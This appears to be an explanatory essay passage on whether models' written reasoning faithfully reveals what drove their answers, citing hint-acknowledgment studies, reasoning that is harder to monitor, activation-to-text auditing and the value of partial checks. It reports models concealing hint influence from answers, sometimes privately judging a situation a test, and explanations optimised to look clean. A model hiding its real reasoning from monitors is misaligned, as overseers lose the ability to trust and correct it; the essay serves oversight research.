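Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is another readable part of an otherwise mostly opaque model. To test whether it reveals what influenced the answer, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark favouring one option. If the answer changes to the hinted option, the model relied on the hint, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

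In a 2025 test, Anthropic found that reasoning models often didn't mention hints in their written reasoning that had changed their answers. *Thought Branches* (2025) cites this result and considers two ways it could happen. The hint could produce an obviously illogical step, or it could slightly bias many steps that each look reasonable. To tell these apart, the study has the model rewrite the rest of its reasoning many times from different points and looks at where the distribution of answers shifts. If the bias is spread over many sentences, a reviewer who reads the reasoning once is unlikely to notice anything wrong.

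Newer tests separate the reasoning from the final answer that the user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced a model with downloadable weights.

| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| reasoning only | 55.4% |
| answer only | 0.5% |
| neither | 11.8% |

A mention of the hint appeared in the answer in about a third of the cases, and in either the answer or the reasoning in 88%. But the method counted keywords, which may also appear in reasoning that dismisses the hint or merely repeats the question. The share of cases with an acknowledgment that the hint mattered could be considerably lower.

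The gap between what a model acknowledges in its reasoning and in its answers varies by model. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. Every model family mentioned hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. An inspector who can obtain the reasoning should therefore not rely on the answers alone.

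A hint is also an easy case, because the researchers planted it and knew what words to look for, which they wouldn't know for an unknown shortcut. A model can also only write about influences that its reasoning registers in some form, and these may not include a tendency it learned from the formatting of its training data.

A model's written reasoning may be becoming weaker evidence of what it relies on. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. The update also cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of the computation happens outside the text, finding no spurious dependency in the text is weaker evidence that the model has none.

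One response is to translate the internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together, one to describe the activity in words and the other to try to reconstruct the activity from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes took a situation to be a test when its written output didn't mention this. The researchers supported such findings with independent methods.

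They also deliberately misaligned a model and ran automated audits on it. Agents with these descriptions did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without access to the model's training data. Every successful team in the hidden-objective audit described earlier had that access, so these automated audits are better evidence that reading a model's activity can uncover an unknown fault.

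But the training explicitly rewards only accurate reconstruction, not faithful or even readable descriptions. A description can also omit what the second model can reconstruct without it or fails to reconstruct at all. As with a sparse autoencoder, the omitted part may matter more than its size suggests.

### Whether a partial check is worth having

The best argument for inspecting a model that nobody fully understands is that a confirmed fault is real whatever else the model contains. If adding a hospital tag changes the diagnosis, nothing learned later about the opaque parts can change that result, and developers can correct the fault or withdraw the model. On this view, requiring a complete explanation first would leave known kinds of faults in place for years.

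Large laboratories have moved towards this position. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith and seven colleagues explain that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly, using experiments to measure progress. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from trying to fully explain neural networks to work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

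The argument against partial checks is that a clean result may lead people to skip more effective tests. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an X-ray model relies on a shortcut, an inspection finds 30% of such faults, and a test at other hospitals finds 50%. If neither raises false alarms, a clean inspection lowers the chance of a fault only from 20% to 15%, but a hospital may take it as a reason to skip the outside test.

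| Checks before use | Chance of putting a faulty model into use |
|---|---|
| none | 20% |
| inspection only | 14% |
| outside test only | 10% |
| both | 7% |

Adding the inspection to the outside test reduces the risk from 10% to 7%, but replacing the outside test with the inspection raises it to 14%, even though the inspection works equally well in both cases. The 7% figure holds only if the two checks miss different faults. A shortcut that the inspection can't detect and that is equally common at the other hospitals would pass both.

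Someone can also optimise a model to make its explanations look clean, so a tool used to train or select the model gives weaker evidence about it.

Discussing Anthropic's plans, Lindsey writes that the worry that models' reasoning may reveal less makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's internal activity directly. Because these tools still need improvement and evaluation, they are safer as an addition to other tests than as a replacement for them. A hospital or regulator that receives a clean report from such a tool should ask which other tests the model has passed and what share of deliberately planted faults the tool found.
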